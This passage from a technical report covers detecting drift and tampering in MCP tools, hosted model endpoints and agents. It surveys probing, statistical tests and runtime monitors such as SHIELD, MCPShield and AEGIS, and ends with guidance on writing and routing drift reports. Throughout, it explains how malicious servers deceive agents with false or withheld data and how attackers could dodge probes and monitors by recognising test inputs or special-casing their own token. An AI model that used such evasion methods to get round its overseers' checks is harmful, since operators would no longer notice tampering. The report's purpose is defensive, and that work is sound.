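Only some of this is drift as defined earlier. The weather tools did the same thing with new data. The reworded error messages are drift, but trivial. The recommender's case is unclear, because AWS may have changed its documentation or the way it ranks pages. So three or four tools drifted, or 5% to 7% of the sample.

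Every server's recorded version stayed the same, so pinning the version would not have prevented any of the changes. The reworded messages have a similar cause to the dependency changes Corelight found in a pinned server.

The sample is too small and selective to give a rate for MCP servers in general. The researchers chose servers that had reputable publishers and needed no access key. Also, ten of the 35 tools that gave perfectly steady answers returned an error for every probe, so their steadiness is almost no evidence of how they handle real work.

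Chen and colleagues also applied exact comparison, with at most 32 probes, to the final set of responses. This test would have refused four tools, including three of the seven that had changed. It would have accepted the other four changed tools, but three of those had only one recorded input, which is too few for the standard rule ever to refuse a tool.

### What probes can miss or damage

**Hidden side effects.** ProbeID would have missed the backdoor in postmark-mcp because the backdoor left the tool's responses unchanged. ProbeID can also compare changes in a tool's state, but only if the host can observe those changes.

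Probing a tool runs it, so probing an email tool sends an email, and probing `create_repository` creates a repository. Chen and colleagues therefore limited their probes to read-only tools and to isolated copies where they couldn't damage anything real. A host shouldn't rely on the `readOnlyHint` annotation to decide which tools are safe to probe, because a false label could lead it to run hundreds of destructive calls.

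Some tools remember earlier calls, so their answers can change even though nobody has changed the tool. The researchers built a counter that adds one on each call and returns the total. When they probed it in a continuing session, even the genuine counter no longer matched its own stored responses, and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. When they started a fresh copy for each test, ProbeID told the genuine counter from an altered one every time. A customer of a remote accounting service usually can't reset it this way unless the provider offers a test account.

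**Untested inputs.** The determinant tool and the batch converter show that hundreds of test inputs can miss a change completely. An attacker can also design a change to go undetected. In one test, an altered tool returned a secret whatever access token it was given, and ProbeID caught it because some probes used invalid tokens. If the tool had made an exception only for the attacker's token, every probe would have returned the expected output.

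If the tool was already malicious at approval, the stored reference responses come from the malicious version. ProbeID would then accept that version and might reject a later, repaired version.

ProbeID adds a tool's normal variation to its detection threshold. One weather tool varied so much that the standard rule accepted a replacement even though it changed every answer.

If the tester always uses the same inputs, an attacker who knows them can answer only those correctly and pass every test. Suppose instead that the tester chooses inputs at random, and a malicious tool answers a share ρ (rho) of all inputs correctly and the rest incorrectly. If the attacker fixes this share before the sampling, m random probes will all receive correct answers with probability ρᵐ. For ρ = 0.9, eight probes miss the wrong answers 43% of the time, and 32 probes miss them about 3% of the time.

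It is hard to keep probes secret from a remote provider, who receives every one. After enough checks, the provider could work out what is in the bank, and even on the first check, a burst of odd questions might stand out from ordinary use. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who sees the probes and adapts. The firm's twenty old invoices are harder to spot because they look like questions an employee might ask, but a set of only twenty is easy to learn.

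### Hosted models used as tools

An agent may also use a hosted model as a tool, for instance to translate letters or sort emails. A provider runs a hosted model on its own machines, and customers call it over the internet. Exact comparison doesn't work well for hosted models because the same model can word an answer in many ways.

Turning off the random choice of words doesn't fully solve this. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice off and produced 80 different outputs. Computers round decimal numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change one word, and the words after it may then change too.

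A tester therefore has to compare many answers from one source with many from another. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced this approach as a formal test for hosted models. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted reference and from the provider. The test then lines up pairs of answers and counts the positions where they agree. If both sources serve the same model, two answers from different sources should agree at about as many positions as two from the same source.

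Some difference will always arise by chance. To allow for this, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. If this happens in fewer than 5% of shuffles, the tester reports a difference.

In Gao and colleagues' simulations, which used 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials. The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven served something different from the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than $1.

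The 11 endpoints hadn't necessarily drifted, because the providers may have served altered models from the first day. To test for drift, the tester would compare an endpoint's answers with its own earlier ones.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to watch some endpoints for changes over time. Some providers return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word or word fragment. These numbers contain far more information than the chosen word alone. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and asked for one word fragment in reply. At the prices they used, this costs about 14 cents per endpoint per year.

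The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Rates differed widely between providers, and none of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed any suspected changes. The method can't distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware, and there was no independent record of real changes to check the results against.

The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply. The other two said they could not share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly. If the detections are right, these changes are unexplained drift.

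The main weakness of log probabilities is that few providers return them. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. The method uses prompts for which two next words are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change to the model alters how often each one appears. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

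A test can correctly detect a change but reveal little about whether it matters. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends an endpoint 800 short requests at regular intervals and compares the answers with an earlier set. In the paper's tests, when the model, its version, its precision or the software running it changed, the monitor detected the change at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in the randomness setting from 0.7 to 0.6.

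The monitor also followed several providers of the same open-weight model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer, was completely stable, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint registered a change. An endpoint like DeepInfra's has no steady behaviour to compare with, so an alarm there carries little information. In December, the monitor detected real drift at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed.

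Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested for a more deliberate change, in which a reseller swaps an expensive model for a cheap one. They asked the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. When models choose "at random", they give some answers more often than others, and this pattern differs even between models from the same company. The test repeats each of five such questions 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint.

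The researchers tried this with 16 current models, presenting each one as each of the others. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of one of these models cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

The test often rejected the right model when the reseller had changed the model's settings. Even small changes, such as adding a neutral instruction before the user's question, caused frequent rejections for some models. In these cases, a customer would be wrong to accuse the reseller of swapping the model but right to conclude that the tool had drifted, because hidden instructions affect how the tool behaves.

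A dishonest reseller could recognise the test inputs and send only those to the genuine model. Miao and colleagues leave this problem for future work. Karvonen and colleagues propose a method that is harder to cheat because it can check any answer, including answers to a customer's real questions.

The checker needs a trusted copy of the model and the random seed, a number that determines the random choices the provider's software makes. With the same seed, the copy should produce almost the same answer. In tests, more than 98% of the word fragments matched exactly. For those that don't match, the method measures how far the provider's output is from the copy's. With about 300 word fragments, it could almost perfectly distinguish a full-precision model from one reduced to 4-bit precision.

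However, outsiders can run this check only on models whose weights are public, and only if the provider shares the seed or lets customers turn random choice off. For closed models, only the provider can run it, but that would still be useful. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and went undetected for weeks.

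### Agents used as tools

An agent that calls another agent depends on a declaration too. In Agent2Agent, an open protocol for communication between agents, the declaration is called an agent card and lists the agent's skills. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) introduces AgentTrust, an open-source program that tests whether an agent behaves as its card describes.

Take an agent whose only declared skill is looking up current weather conditions in cities. AgentTrust reads the card and generates three kinds of question:

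- Questions within the agent's scope, such as the weather in Paris, which it should answer.
- Questions clearly outside it, such as a request to schedule a meeting, which it should refuse.
- Near misses, such as how much snow fell in Boston last winter, which concern the weather but not current conditions.

A language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it respects the declared scope. If the operator also has access to the agent's trace, a record of the tools it called while answering, AgentTrust checks that too. It learns which tools are normal from the questions within scope, and a language model judges whether each of those tools fits a declared skill. AgentTrust then lowers the score if the trace contradicts the answer.

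| Violation | Example | What the trace shows | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope leakage | Asked about hiking trails, the agent recommends some and adds the weather | A call to the declared weather tool | Halved |
| Answer and behaviour diverge | The agent politely refuses a request outside its scope | A call to an undeclared tool | Zero for the whole agent |
| Parametric override | Asked about the weather in Tokyo, the agent describes the general climate from memory | No tool call | Zero for that answer |

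The second violation shows why traces are valuable. A test that checked only the answer would give the refusal a high score. However, a firm that calls another company's agent normally sees only the answers. Even if that company supplied the traces, the firm would have to trust that they were complete.

AgentTrust compares an agent with its declaration, so a low score alone isn't evidence of drift. An operator could check for drift by saving the questions, answers and traces when the agent is approved, then repeating the questions later. Since agents vary their wording, the operator would need to ask each question several times, as with hosted models.

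Red Hat acknowledges several limits. The program tests single questions, not long conversations. It works less well for agents with dozens of tools, because the normal questions may never trigger some of the legitimate tools. The model that judges the answers may share the weaknesses of the agent it judges, and a malicious agent could word its answers to win a favourable judgement.

Red Hat's announcement gives no error rates, and false alarms are likely on the near misses. Red Hat found that violations were most common on these questions, but reasonable people would disagree about whether answering them is a violation. Many users would be glad if a weather agent told them how much snow fell in Boston last winter, but AgentTrust would mark the agent down for answering.

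## Monitoring a tool during real calls

A host can also look for drift in the calls an agent makes during its ordinary work. Unlike probing, this gives the provider no test questions to recognise, and it covers the inputs the user cares about. However, the host has no stored answer to check the reply against. When an employee asks about an invoice for the first time, a monitor can only compare the reply with earlier replies about other invoices.

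A monitor can watch a tool's responses or what the tool does on the computer where it runs, such as opening files, starting programs and making network connections. Many changes in behaviour show up in only one of these.

| Change | In the responses | In the effects on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| `find_invoice` starts to count bank transfers | Some answers differ | Nothing unusual |
| The Git server stops overwriting files | An error message | The tool no longer writes the file |
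| A search tool starts uploading queries to a new address | Nothing unusual | A new network connection |
| postmark-mcp adds a blind copy to each email | Nothing unusual | Almost nothing unusual |

The last row suggests that watching effects would not have caught the best-known rug pull. A blind copy only adds a recipient to the same message, so the tool would still have connected only to Postmark. To detect the change, a monitor would have had to read the request before the tool encrypted it.

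King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured how much each kind of evidence reveals. They recorded 4,047 sessions of an agent working inside an isolated container. Some sessions included an attack, such as malicious code that they had added to one of 31 real MCP servers. For each session they kept the application's records (the user's prompt, the tool list and the transcript) and a log of system calls, which are requests a program makes to the core of the operating system, for example to open a file.

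Ten detectors then scored the sessions using the application's records, the system calls or both. The table gives the average chance that a detector scored a random malicious session above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

| Attack | Application's records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying secrets into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
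| Running a malicious command | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Planting a misleading reference in retrieved text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Steering the agent towards a preferred option | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

A secret copied into a log never appears in the transcript, and misleading text causes no unusual system calls. Combining transcripts with system calls gave the best score for 11 of the 12 types of attack. But the detectors had been given labelled examples of the same attacks, and they judged each session without reference to earlier ones. The scores therefore show where signs of malice appear, but are weaker evidence of how well a monitor would notice that a tool had changed.

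### Comparing responses with earlier ones

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, studied servers that answer honestly for a while and then start returning false or incomplete results, while their declarations stay the same. Their defence, SHIELD, sits between the host and the server and checks each response before the model reads it. It has three layers:

- **Structure.** SHIELD looks for missing content, such as an empty result from a tool that used to return records, or a blank field that earlier responses always filled. It also looks for field names on a list of suspicious ones.
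- **Statistics.** It compares numbers, field names, record counts and timing with a baseline from the tool's earlier responses.
- **Model judgement.** A language model can compare the response with an earlier one and with the user's request, then rate it clean, suspicious or compromised. This layer is optional and costs one model call per response.

If a layer raises a serious enough warning, SHIELD blocks the response and gives the agent an error message instead.

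The statistical layer checks numbers using the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the earlier values. Suppose the middle half of the small firm's invoices lies between £300 and £700, a spread of £400. A monitor that allows values up to, say, three spreads above the middle half would flag anything over £1,900. It would pass an invoice that the tool wrongly reports as £460 instead of £640, and it would flag the firm's first £5,000 order even if the order was genuine.

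The researchers tested SHIELD on 360 tasks, ten for each combination of nine attack types and four domains. Six models acted as the agent: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5 Flash. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer adopted the server's false version, and failed if the agent answered correctly or pointed out the manipulation. Sessions in which the agent never received an altered response didn't count. The main results rely on the structural and statistical layers.

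| Domain | Successful attacks without SHIELD | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Browser automation | 70.6% | 26.8% |
| Financial analysis | 73.8% | 28.9% |
| Location and navigation | 63.7% | 50.7% |
| Managing code repositories | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| All tasks | 69.5% | 42.7% |

SHIELD helped little with code repositories. Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the repositories' large responses, whose many fields vary so much that the baseline is noisy and an omission is easy to overlook.

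The averages also combine types of attack with different success rates. Agents readily believed false data but mostly ignored attempts to make them hand over secrets. The most direct of these attempts succeeded in only 5% to 11% of cases, even without SHIELD. Model developers train their models to resist suspicious instructions, but a wrong share price contains no instructions.

The researchers argue that the server's accurate early answers make the agent less wary. That may be right, but they report no comparison with servers that gave false answers from the first call. Agents might believe a wrong share price from such a server just as readily.

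SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest calls on average, and between 1.0% and 15.5% depending on the type of attack under test. A session usually contains several calls, so the rate per session is higher. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in ten honest calls would be:

```
1 − (1 − 0.077)^10 = 1 − 0.449 ≈ 55%
```

The true figure is probably lower, because false alarms tend to cluster on tools whose answers vary. It would still be too high for a host that stops work at every alarm. An alarm is also less likely to indicate a malicious change when such changes are rare.

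**Authentic data about the wrong thing.** Some of the test servers returned real data about a different company or repository from the one the agent requested. This attack succeeded in 90.6% of cases without SHIELD and 74.0% with it. A real invoice for another customer has a plausible amount, a valid date and all the usual fields, so its structure and statistics don't reveal the substitution. The third layer might do better because it compares the response with the request, but the main results don't include a test of this. Checking the response against an independent record, such as the firm's own copy of the invoice, is more dependable.

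**Withheld data.** When a server stopped returning data, SHIELD could detect the gap but had no other source to fill it from. These attacks succeeded almost every time, with or without SHIELD, because the user still didn't get an answer. They also make SHIELD's overall result worse. Across the other eight attack types, weighted equally, SHIELD reduced the attack success rate from about 66% to about 36%. Detecting withheld data still helps somewhat, because the agent can stop and name the faulty tool instead of retrying until it runs out of time.

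The tasks mostly involved looking things up. None required an irreversible action such as a payment, where a false alarm and a missed attack would both do more harm.

### Scoring drift over time

SHIELD decides whether to block a response, but an unusual response isn't necessarily a harmful one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, separate the two questions more explicitly. Their system checks a server at three stages:

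1. Before the agent uses a server, MCPShield makes test calls with invented data, and a language model judges whether the results fit each tool's description.
2. During real calls, the server runs in a sandbox that permits only certain files and network addresses. MCPShield blocks anything else and records what the server does.
3. After the first five calls, which form the baseline, MCPShield compares recent behaviour with that baseline every three calls. A language model scores the drift from 1 to 5, and MCPShield can reject the server if the score is high enough. The default threshold is 4.

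Under the third-stage instructions, the model should not treat a change alone as malicious, since changes such as a new network address or an extra tool can be harmless. It should give a high score only if the tool's behaviour conflicts with its description or has risky side effects.

This rule should prevent many false alarms about ordinary updates, but it makes the score a measure of danger more than drift. The GitHub server's new default for `private` would probably score low, because the old description fitted both behaviours. Someone who wants to know about every unexplained change would also need MCPShield's list of observed changes.

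Zhou and colleagues tested MCPShield with six models on 76 malicious servers from six collections of attacks. The agents avoided harm in 10.05% of cases without it and 95.30% with it. One of the collections consisted of rug pulls, which succeeded every time against undefended agents. MCPShield stopped about 90% of them, and the average across the six models shows where:

| Stage | Share of rug pulls stopped |
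|---|---|
| Test calls before use | 25% |
| Sandbox and records during calls | 47% |
| Drift score after calls | 18% |
| Not stopped | 10% |

The drift score looks weak here partly because it comes last. It applied only to the roughly 28% that had passed the other two stages, and it stopped nearly two-thirds of those. The 25% in the first row is harder to interpret. Test calls shouldn't find anything wrong with a server that is still honest, so some of the test servers may have shown signs of malice from the start.

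MCPShield's false alarm rate varied much more with the choice of model. It wrongly rejected 2.35% of harmless servers with GPT-4o mini, 18.82% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 29.41% with Qwen3-235B. The paper's abstract describes the system as avoiding false positives, which is hard to reconcile with the last two figures. The sample was also small. For five of the six models, the reported rates are consistent with only 17 harmless servers, in which case one wrong rejection would add almost six percentage points. Newer models might judge better, but an operator would have to remeasure the false alarm rate after every change of model.

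MCPShield also needs to run the server itself, because its sandbox can't record what a remote server does.

### Watching system calls

A monitor can record a local tool's effects without relying on the tool to report them, because a program can't normally open a file or a network connection without making a system call. On Linux, an administrator can log these calls as they happen using eBPF, a feature that runs small programs inside the operating system's kernel.

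Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built such a monitor, AEGIS, for AI agents on shared scientific computing clusters. It is meant for cases in which poisoned data or a compromised tool takes control of an authorised agent. Passwords and permissions don't help because the agent already has them.

AEGIS checks each agent against a written profile of limits, not a learned model of normal behaviour. The profile covers the folders the agent may read, the addresses it may contact, the programs it may run and the amount of data it may send. The operator can write the profile by hand, start from a template or have a language model draft it from the task. A collector on each machine reports the agent's system calls at regular intervals, and a central program compares them with the profile.

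The researchers staged four kinds of attack, three times each, and AEGIS detected all twelve. The delay depended almost entirely on the interval between reports:

| Interval | Median delay | Processor time used by the central checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.439% |
| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.039% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.0039% |

The delay is half the interval because the researchers started each attack midway between two reports. An attack that began just after a report would go unnoticed for nearly the whole interval.

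Half a second is fast, but AEGIS detects a violation only after it has happened. At the one-second setting, the median amount of data sent before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. Even 50 bytes is enough for a password or many kinds of access key. For secrets like these, a sandbox that blocks the connection in advance is safer.

Recording the system calls slows a program more than checking them does. In stress tests that repeated a single operation continuously, recording made opening files 24% slower, reading them 28% slower and opening network connections 4% slower. Ordinary programs spend much of their time on other things, so they should slow down far less.

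AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 harmless actions in six workflows. This is encouraging, but with so few actions, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% per action. Li and colleagues claim only that they observed no false positives on this set. A written profile with generous limits should cause fewer false alarms than a learned baseline, but those limits also permit more drift. If the profile lets a tool read a whole folder and the tool has only ever read one file in it, a new version could read the rest without crossing any limit.

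AEGIS also has to trust the operating system it runs on. An attacker with full control of the machine could falsify the records.

System calls can serve as evidence about one tool only if they can be traced to it. King and colleagues gave every session its own container and recorder. In a check with three sessions running at once, none of the 8,240 recorded events went to the wrong log. A host could likewise give each server its own container and recorder. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a related system that links an agent's exchanges with its language model to the effects that follow on the machine, which helps an investigator see why something happened. System-level recording can also make probes more informative. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), the auditor runs a server in an isolated container, sends it hostile inputs and logs the files and connections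 it uses.

None of this works for a remote server, because the host's system calls show only a connection to the provider. If the small firm's accounting provider began copying customer names to an advertiser, the firm's machines would behave as before.

Some effects of a remote tool are visible in places the provider doesn't control. For example, the owner of a GitHub account can check on GitHub whether a new repository is public, whatever the tool reported. Such checks help with tools that act on the user's accounts elsewhere, but they don't reveal whether a provider misuses the data it receives.

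### The baseline problem

A monitor that learns a tool's normal behaviour can only detect changes that happen after it has learned it. SHIELD builds a new baseline from the first calls of each session, so it can detect a server that changes halfway through a task. Its test sessions had at most 15 calls. But most providers install new versions between sessions, and SHIELD would then build its baseline from the changed behaviour. To detect drift between March and June, a host would have to keep the baseline from March.

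AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, a guide for companies that run agents, warns that a baseline never updated after deployment will eventually make every day look abnormal. It recommends collecting data for two to four weeks and then updating the baseline on a rolling basis, weekly for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or less often for stable ones.

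A rolling baseline can absorb the change it is supposed to detect. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) simulated an agent that gradually moved from mostly reading data to mostly writing and sending it. One detector compared recent actions with the agent's own history. Its score rose to 0.388 at step 261, then fell to 0.270 by step 299 because the history had filled with the new behaviour. A measure that used a fixed record from the start kept rising. Rules that only banned particular actions never raised an alarm because the agent took none of them.

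The simulation illustrates the problem reasonably well, but it is weak evidence that the fixed record would work as a practical detector. The fixed-record score didn't reach its alarm level until step 256, more than 200 steps after the change began. The two scores also use different scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly, and the experiment examined an agent's choice of tools rather than a tool's responses.

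Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, found a similar effect in simulated walking robots whose sensor readings slowly went wrong. Detectors treated the errors as normal variation when they grew below a certain rate, but caught nearly all of them slightly above it. Changing a detector's sensitivity moved this threshold but didn't remove it. The least stable robot often fell over before any detector had enough data to raise an alarm. Robots are only an analogy for software tools, but a monitor that needs many calls to confirm a change will allow those calls before it reports the change.

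The advice from AWS and the result from Fernandez are compatible if the host keeps both a rolling baseline and a fixed one. The rolling baseline can detect sudden changes in a tool whose normal behaviour shifts over time, while the fixed baseline shows how far the tool has drifted since approval. The host should replace the fixed baseline only after someone has reviewed and accepted the accumulated change, because replacing it automatically every month would turn it into another rolling baseline.

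Even a well-kept baseline can mislead if something other than the tool changes. Unlike a tester who sends probes, a monitor can't choose the inputs. If the firm wins a few large customers, the invoice amounts will jump even though `find_invoice` hasn't changed. A change on the user's own computer can also look like drift. During their eleven weeks of recordings, Chen and colleagues saw a file server start to list different directories because of a change on the machine they were measuring from, and they left that tool out of their count of drifting tools.

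A baseline, like a set of stored probe responses, is useless as a standard of good behaviour if the tool was already misbehaving when the monitor learned it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that this creates a dilemma for attackers. If a server behaves as declared at first to pass the approval checks, the monitor learns a clean baseline against which later changes stand out. Misbehaving from the first call avoids that comparison, but the server then has to get past the approval checks.

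Honest mistakes cause the same trouble. In March, `find_invoice` ignored bank transfers, so a monitor that started then would have learned to expect many old invoices to be reported as unpaid. After the provider's fix in June, the tool would have suddenly reported those invoices as paid, and the monitor would have raised its first alarm on the day the answers became correct.

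## What explains a change, and how to report one that is unexplained

When a monitor raises an alarm about `find_invoice` in June, the small firm learns that the tool now answers differently, but not why. A repair, a new bug or deliberate tampering could each cause the same alarm. To tell them apart, the firm needs an explanation of the change and a way to judge whether that explanation is good enough.

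MCP has no settled rule for this. The Model Context Protocol charter for a security interest group leaves open whether a change after approval is ordinary versioning, a reason to ask for approval again or a security event. The four conditions below are a proposal, not an established standard:

- **Source.** The explanation comes from a party responsible for the tool, and the user can verify that it does.
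- **Change.** It identifies what changed.
- **Match.** That change would produce the difference people observed.
- **Check.** Someone, preferably not the provider, has tested whether it does.

The new default in the GitHub server meets all four criteria. The developers' public proposal implies that only calls that omit `private` should behave differently, and Kim and Kang found this in their tests. Many other changes come with much less evidence of their cause.

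| Case | Source | Change | Match | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed release with no notes | Yes, if nobody has stolen the key | No | No | Nothing to check |
| Note reading "bug fixes" | Yes, if the provider published it | No | Impossible to tell | Nothing to check |
| Library update that rewords error messages | Not until the tool's publisher confirms it | Perhaps, in the library's notes | Probably | Easy for a local package |
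| Server moved to a new host | The publisher's account, at least | Yes | For the address only | Needs a second source |

**A signed release with no notes** does not explain why the answers changed. The provider's signature would be just as valid on a repair to `find_invoice` as on a version that secretly uploads invoices.

A signature is more useful when it can be traced to the source code. Docker (2025) ties each MCP server it builds to a specific Git commit, a saved state of the code. A developer can compare two commits to see which lines changed. Someone still has to work out whether those lines caused the difference in behaviour.

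**A note reading "bug fixes"** fits any difference, so no test could show it to be wrong. Suppose the provider had instead written "Invoices paid by bank transfer now count as paid", and six of the firm's twenty old invoices had changed from unpaid to paid. The firm could check its bank statements to see whether customers paid those six by transfer. If a seventh invoice had changed from paid to unpaid, the note wouldn't explain that part of the drift.

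Even a specific and correct note can be incomplete. The developer of postmark-mcp could have announced a real improvement in version 1.0.16 and left out the blind copy, and users who checked the improvement would have found that it worked. An explanation therefore covers only the differences that someone has observed.

**A library that rewords error messages.** Chen and colleagues saw error messages change during their eleven-week replay and thought a library was the probable cause. A user of a local package can test for this by running the same release of the tool with the old library and then with the new one. If the wording changes, the library is the cause.

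Requiring a responsible source looks too strict here, because the user would know the cause without being told. For a reworded message, most people could reasonably stop investigating at that point. But the experiment doesn't show whether the tool's publisher knows about the new library or intends to keep it, and this matters more if the library handles encryption or payments.

When a server moves to a new host, a changed address in the registry shows only that someone with access to the publisher's account made the change. That person could be a thief, so the firm should look for confirmation through a channel the thief probably doesn't control, such as a phone number in its contract. A change of hosting company explains only the new address, so if the server's answers have also changed, the provider has to explain that separately.

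A firm that understands exactly why a tool now behaves differently may still reject the change.

### What to put in a report

A report of unexplained drift should contain enough detail for a stranger to repeat the test, because its readers may have no reason to trust the person who wrote it. It should identify what the tool's behaviour was compared with, since a difference from the tool's description and a difference from its earlier responses are separate findings. It should also show how much the tool's answers normally vary.

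Some of the evidence will usually be missing. A customer of a remote server can normally report only the tool's inputs and outputs, so the report should state that nobody observed the tool's effects.

Here is a report about an invented currency converter. All the names, dates and rates are made up.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | `convert_currency` on the remote server fx.example, version 3.2.0 in both tests. The fingerprint of its definition has not changed. |
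| Reference and date | Responses saved at approval on 9 March 2026. The description, then and now: "Converts an amount at the central bank's reference rate for the given date." |
| Inputs | 20 conversions for past dates, 12 of them from euros. Example: 100 EUR to USD for 2 March 2026. |
| Expected result | 110.00 USD, as in March |
| Observed result | 108.35 USD on 14 and 15 October 2026. All 12 conversions from euros came out 1.5% lower than in March. The other eight matched. |
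| Repetitions and normal variation | Five calls per input on each of the three days. The five answers were always identical. |
| Other causes considered | The central bank's published rates for these dates are the same as in March. |
| Possible harm | A quote for 10,000 EUR would be 165 USD too low. No known loss so far. |
| Action taken | Stopped using the tool for quotes on 14 October. Wrote to the publisher on 15 October. |
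| Still unknown | The cause, the date of the change, whether other users see it, and what the tool does with its inputs |

The test uses past dates for the same reason the firm used old invoices. The expected and observed results are separate entries, as in the output of Gupta's ToolContractGate, so that a reader can dispute one without disputing the other.

The table contains observations, such as "The tool returned 108.35 instead of 110.00", and no accusations against the publisher. Writing "The publisher is skimming 1.5%" would be an accusation, and a poor one, because the tool only calculates and never handles the money. The constant gap does suggest a fee or margin, which the reporter can mention as a guess. Kraishan similarly described the results of the registry scan as risk indicators rather than verified exploits.

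Suppose the publisher replies from its usual support address: "Since 6 October we have subtracted a 1.5% margin from conversions out of euros, to match what card companies charge." That change would lower those 12 results and not affect the other eight. The reporter can check this by converting ten new amounts from euros and ten from other currencies. If the results fit, the change explains the drift. But the tool's description still refers to the reference rate, so the reporter should ask the publisher to correct it.

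Different people need different parts of this report:

- **The user** needs to know which past answers may be wrong. "Dollar quotes since March may be 1.5% too low" is more useful than the full table.
- **The operator**, who runs the host, needs the whole report and a list of the affected calls.
- **The publisher** needs the exact inputs, results and times, with the time zone, to find the calls in its own logs. It doesn't need the agent's conversation with the user.
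- **The registry** needs the server's registered name and version, and evidence that the entry breaks one of its rules.
- **Other users** need a short test that they can run themselves, along with the publisher's answer.

### Private notice, secrets and corrections

The reporter has to decide whether to tell the publisher privately before telling everyone else. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public catalogue that gives security flaws their identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list the usual elements of a disclosure policy, such as notifying the supplier, setting expectations for response times, and keeping the flaw confidential while the supplier prepares a fix. The programme doesn't require any particular policy.

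Secrecy makes sense for a flaw like the one in the Git server, because publishing the argument that overwrites files would help attackers before users had updated. It makes less sense for the converter, because attackers can't use the news that some conversions are 1.5% low, and a long delay would leave other users with wrong figures. Giving the publisher a few days to answer seems reasonable. If a tool is stealing data, as postmark-mcp was, even a few days is too long, and the reporter should alert the package library and known users at the same time as the publisher.

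Logs of tool calls can contain customer names, passwords and access keys. It is safest to repeat the test with invented inputs and publish only those results. If a working key has already appeared in a shared log, its owner has to revoke it even if the key is deleted from the report, because someone may have copied it.

Kraishan's census found a few credentials in public code that appeared to be live. Kraishan reported them through the hosting platform's private channels and to the companies that issued them, and withheld the affected rows from the published data. The published findings also replace each server's identity with a salted hash, a fingerprint computed with an extra value that makes the original name hard to guess. This keeps the data from serving as a list of targets, but it also prevents users from looking up their own servers. A report about one drifting tool has to name it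 to be useful, so the reporter should take more care over the evidence.

The reporter should give the publisher a chance to answer before publication where that is safe, and should publish any answer next to the findings. The CVE Program has a formal version of this, in which anyone can dispute a record. If the programme marks a record as disputed, the record must include an explanation. Programme members that display the record must show both the mark and the explanation, so that readers see the disagreement as well as the original claim.

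False reports can do real damage. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) collects reports of malicious packages, which the OSV database distributes to security scanners. daily.dev's *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives* reports that OSV withdrew 157 such reports on 26 May 2026. They came from Amazon Inspector, an automated scanner, and nobody had validated them. They named packages including the popular web framework FastAPI and numerous MCP servers. Plushcap's article of the same title adds that the errors caused software builds to fail and that maintainers had to prove their projects were sound.

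OpenSSF's *Malicious Packages* describes how to correct such a report. Someone opens an issue naming the package and the wrongly listed versions. If the whole report is false, the maintainers move it to a folder of withdrawn reports and add the withdrawal time. If only some versions are harmless, they list those as false positives. Keeping the withdrawn report is better than deleting it, because a scanner that has already copied the claim can then find the correction.

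The same risk applies to drift detectors that share their findings. Zhou and colleagues propose that MCPShield should pass signatures of malicious servers to other users. MCPShield raises false alarms with some models, so automatic sharing could spread one host's mistakes to everyone. A person should repeat the test before an organisation shares an alarm.

### Where a report can go

Most existing channels accept reports of harm or of security flaws. The converter's lower results, or a search tool's new ranking, may be neither.

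| Channel | What it accepts | Can it carry harmless but undeclared change? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records | Security vulnerabilities | No |
| Malicious-package databases | Packages that do harm when someone installs or uses them | No |
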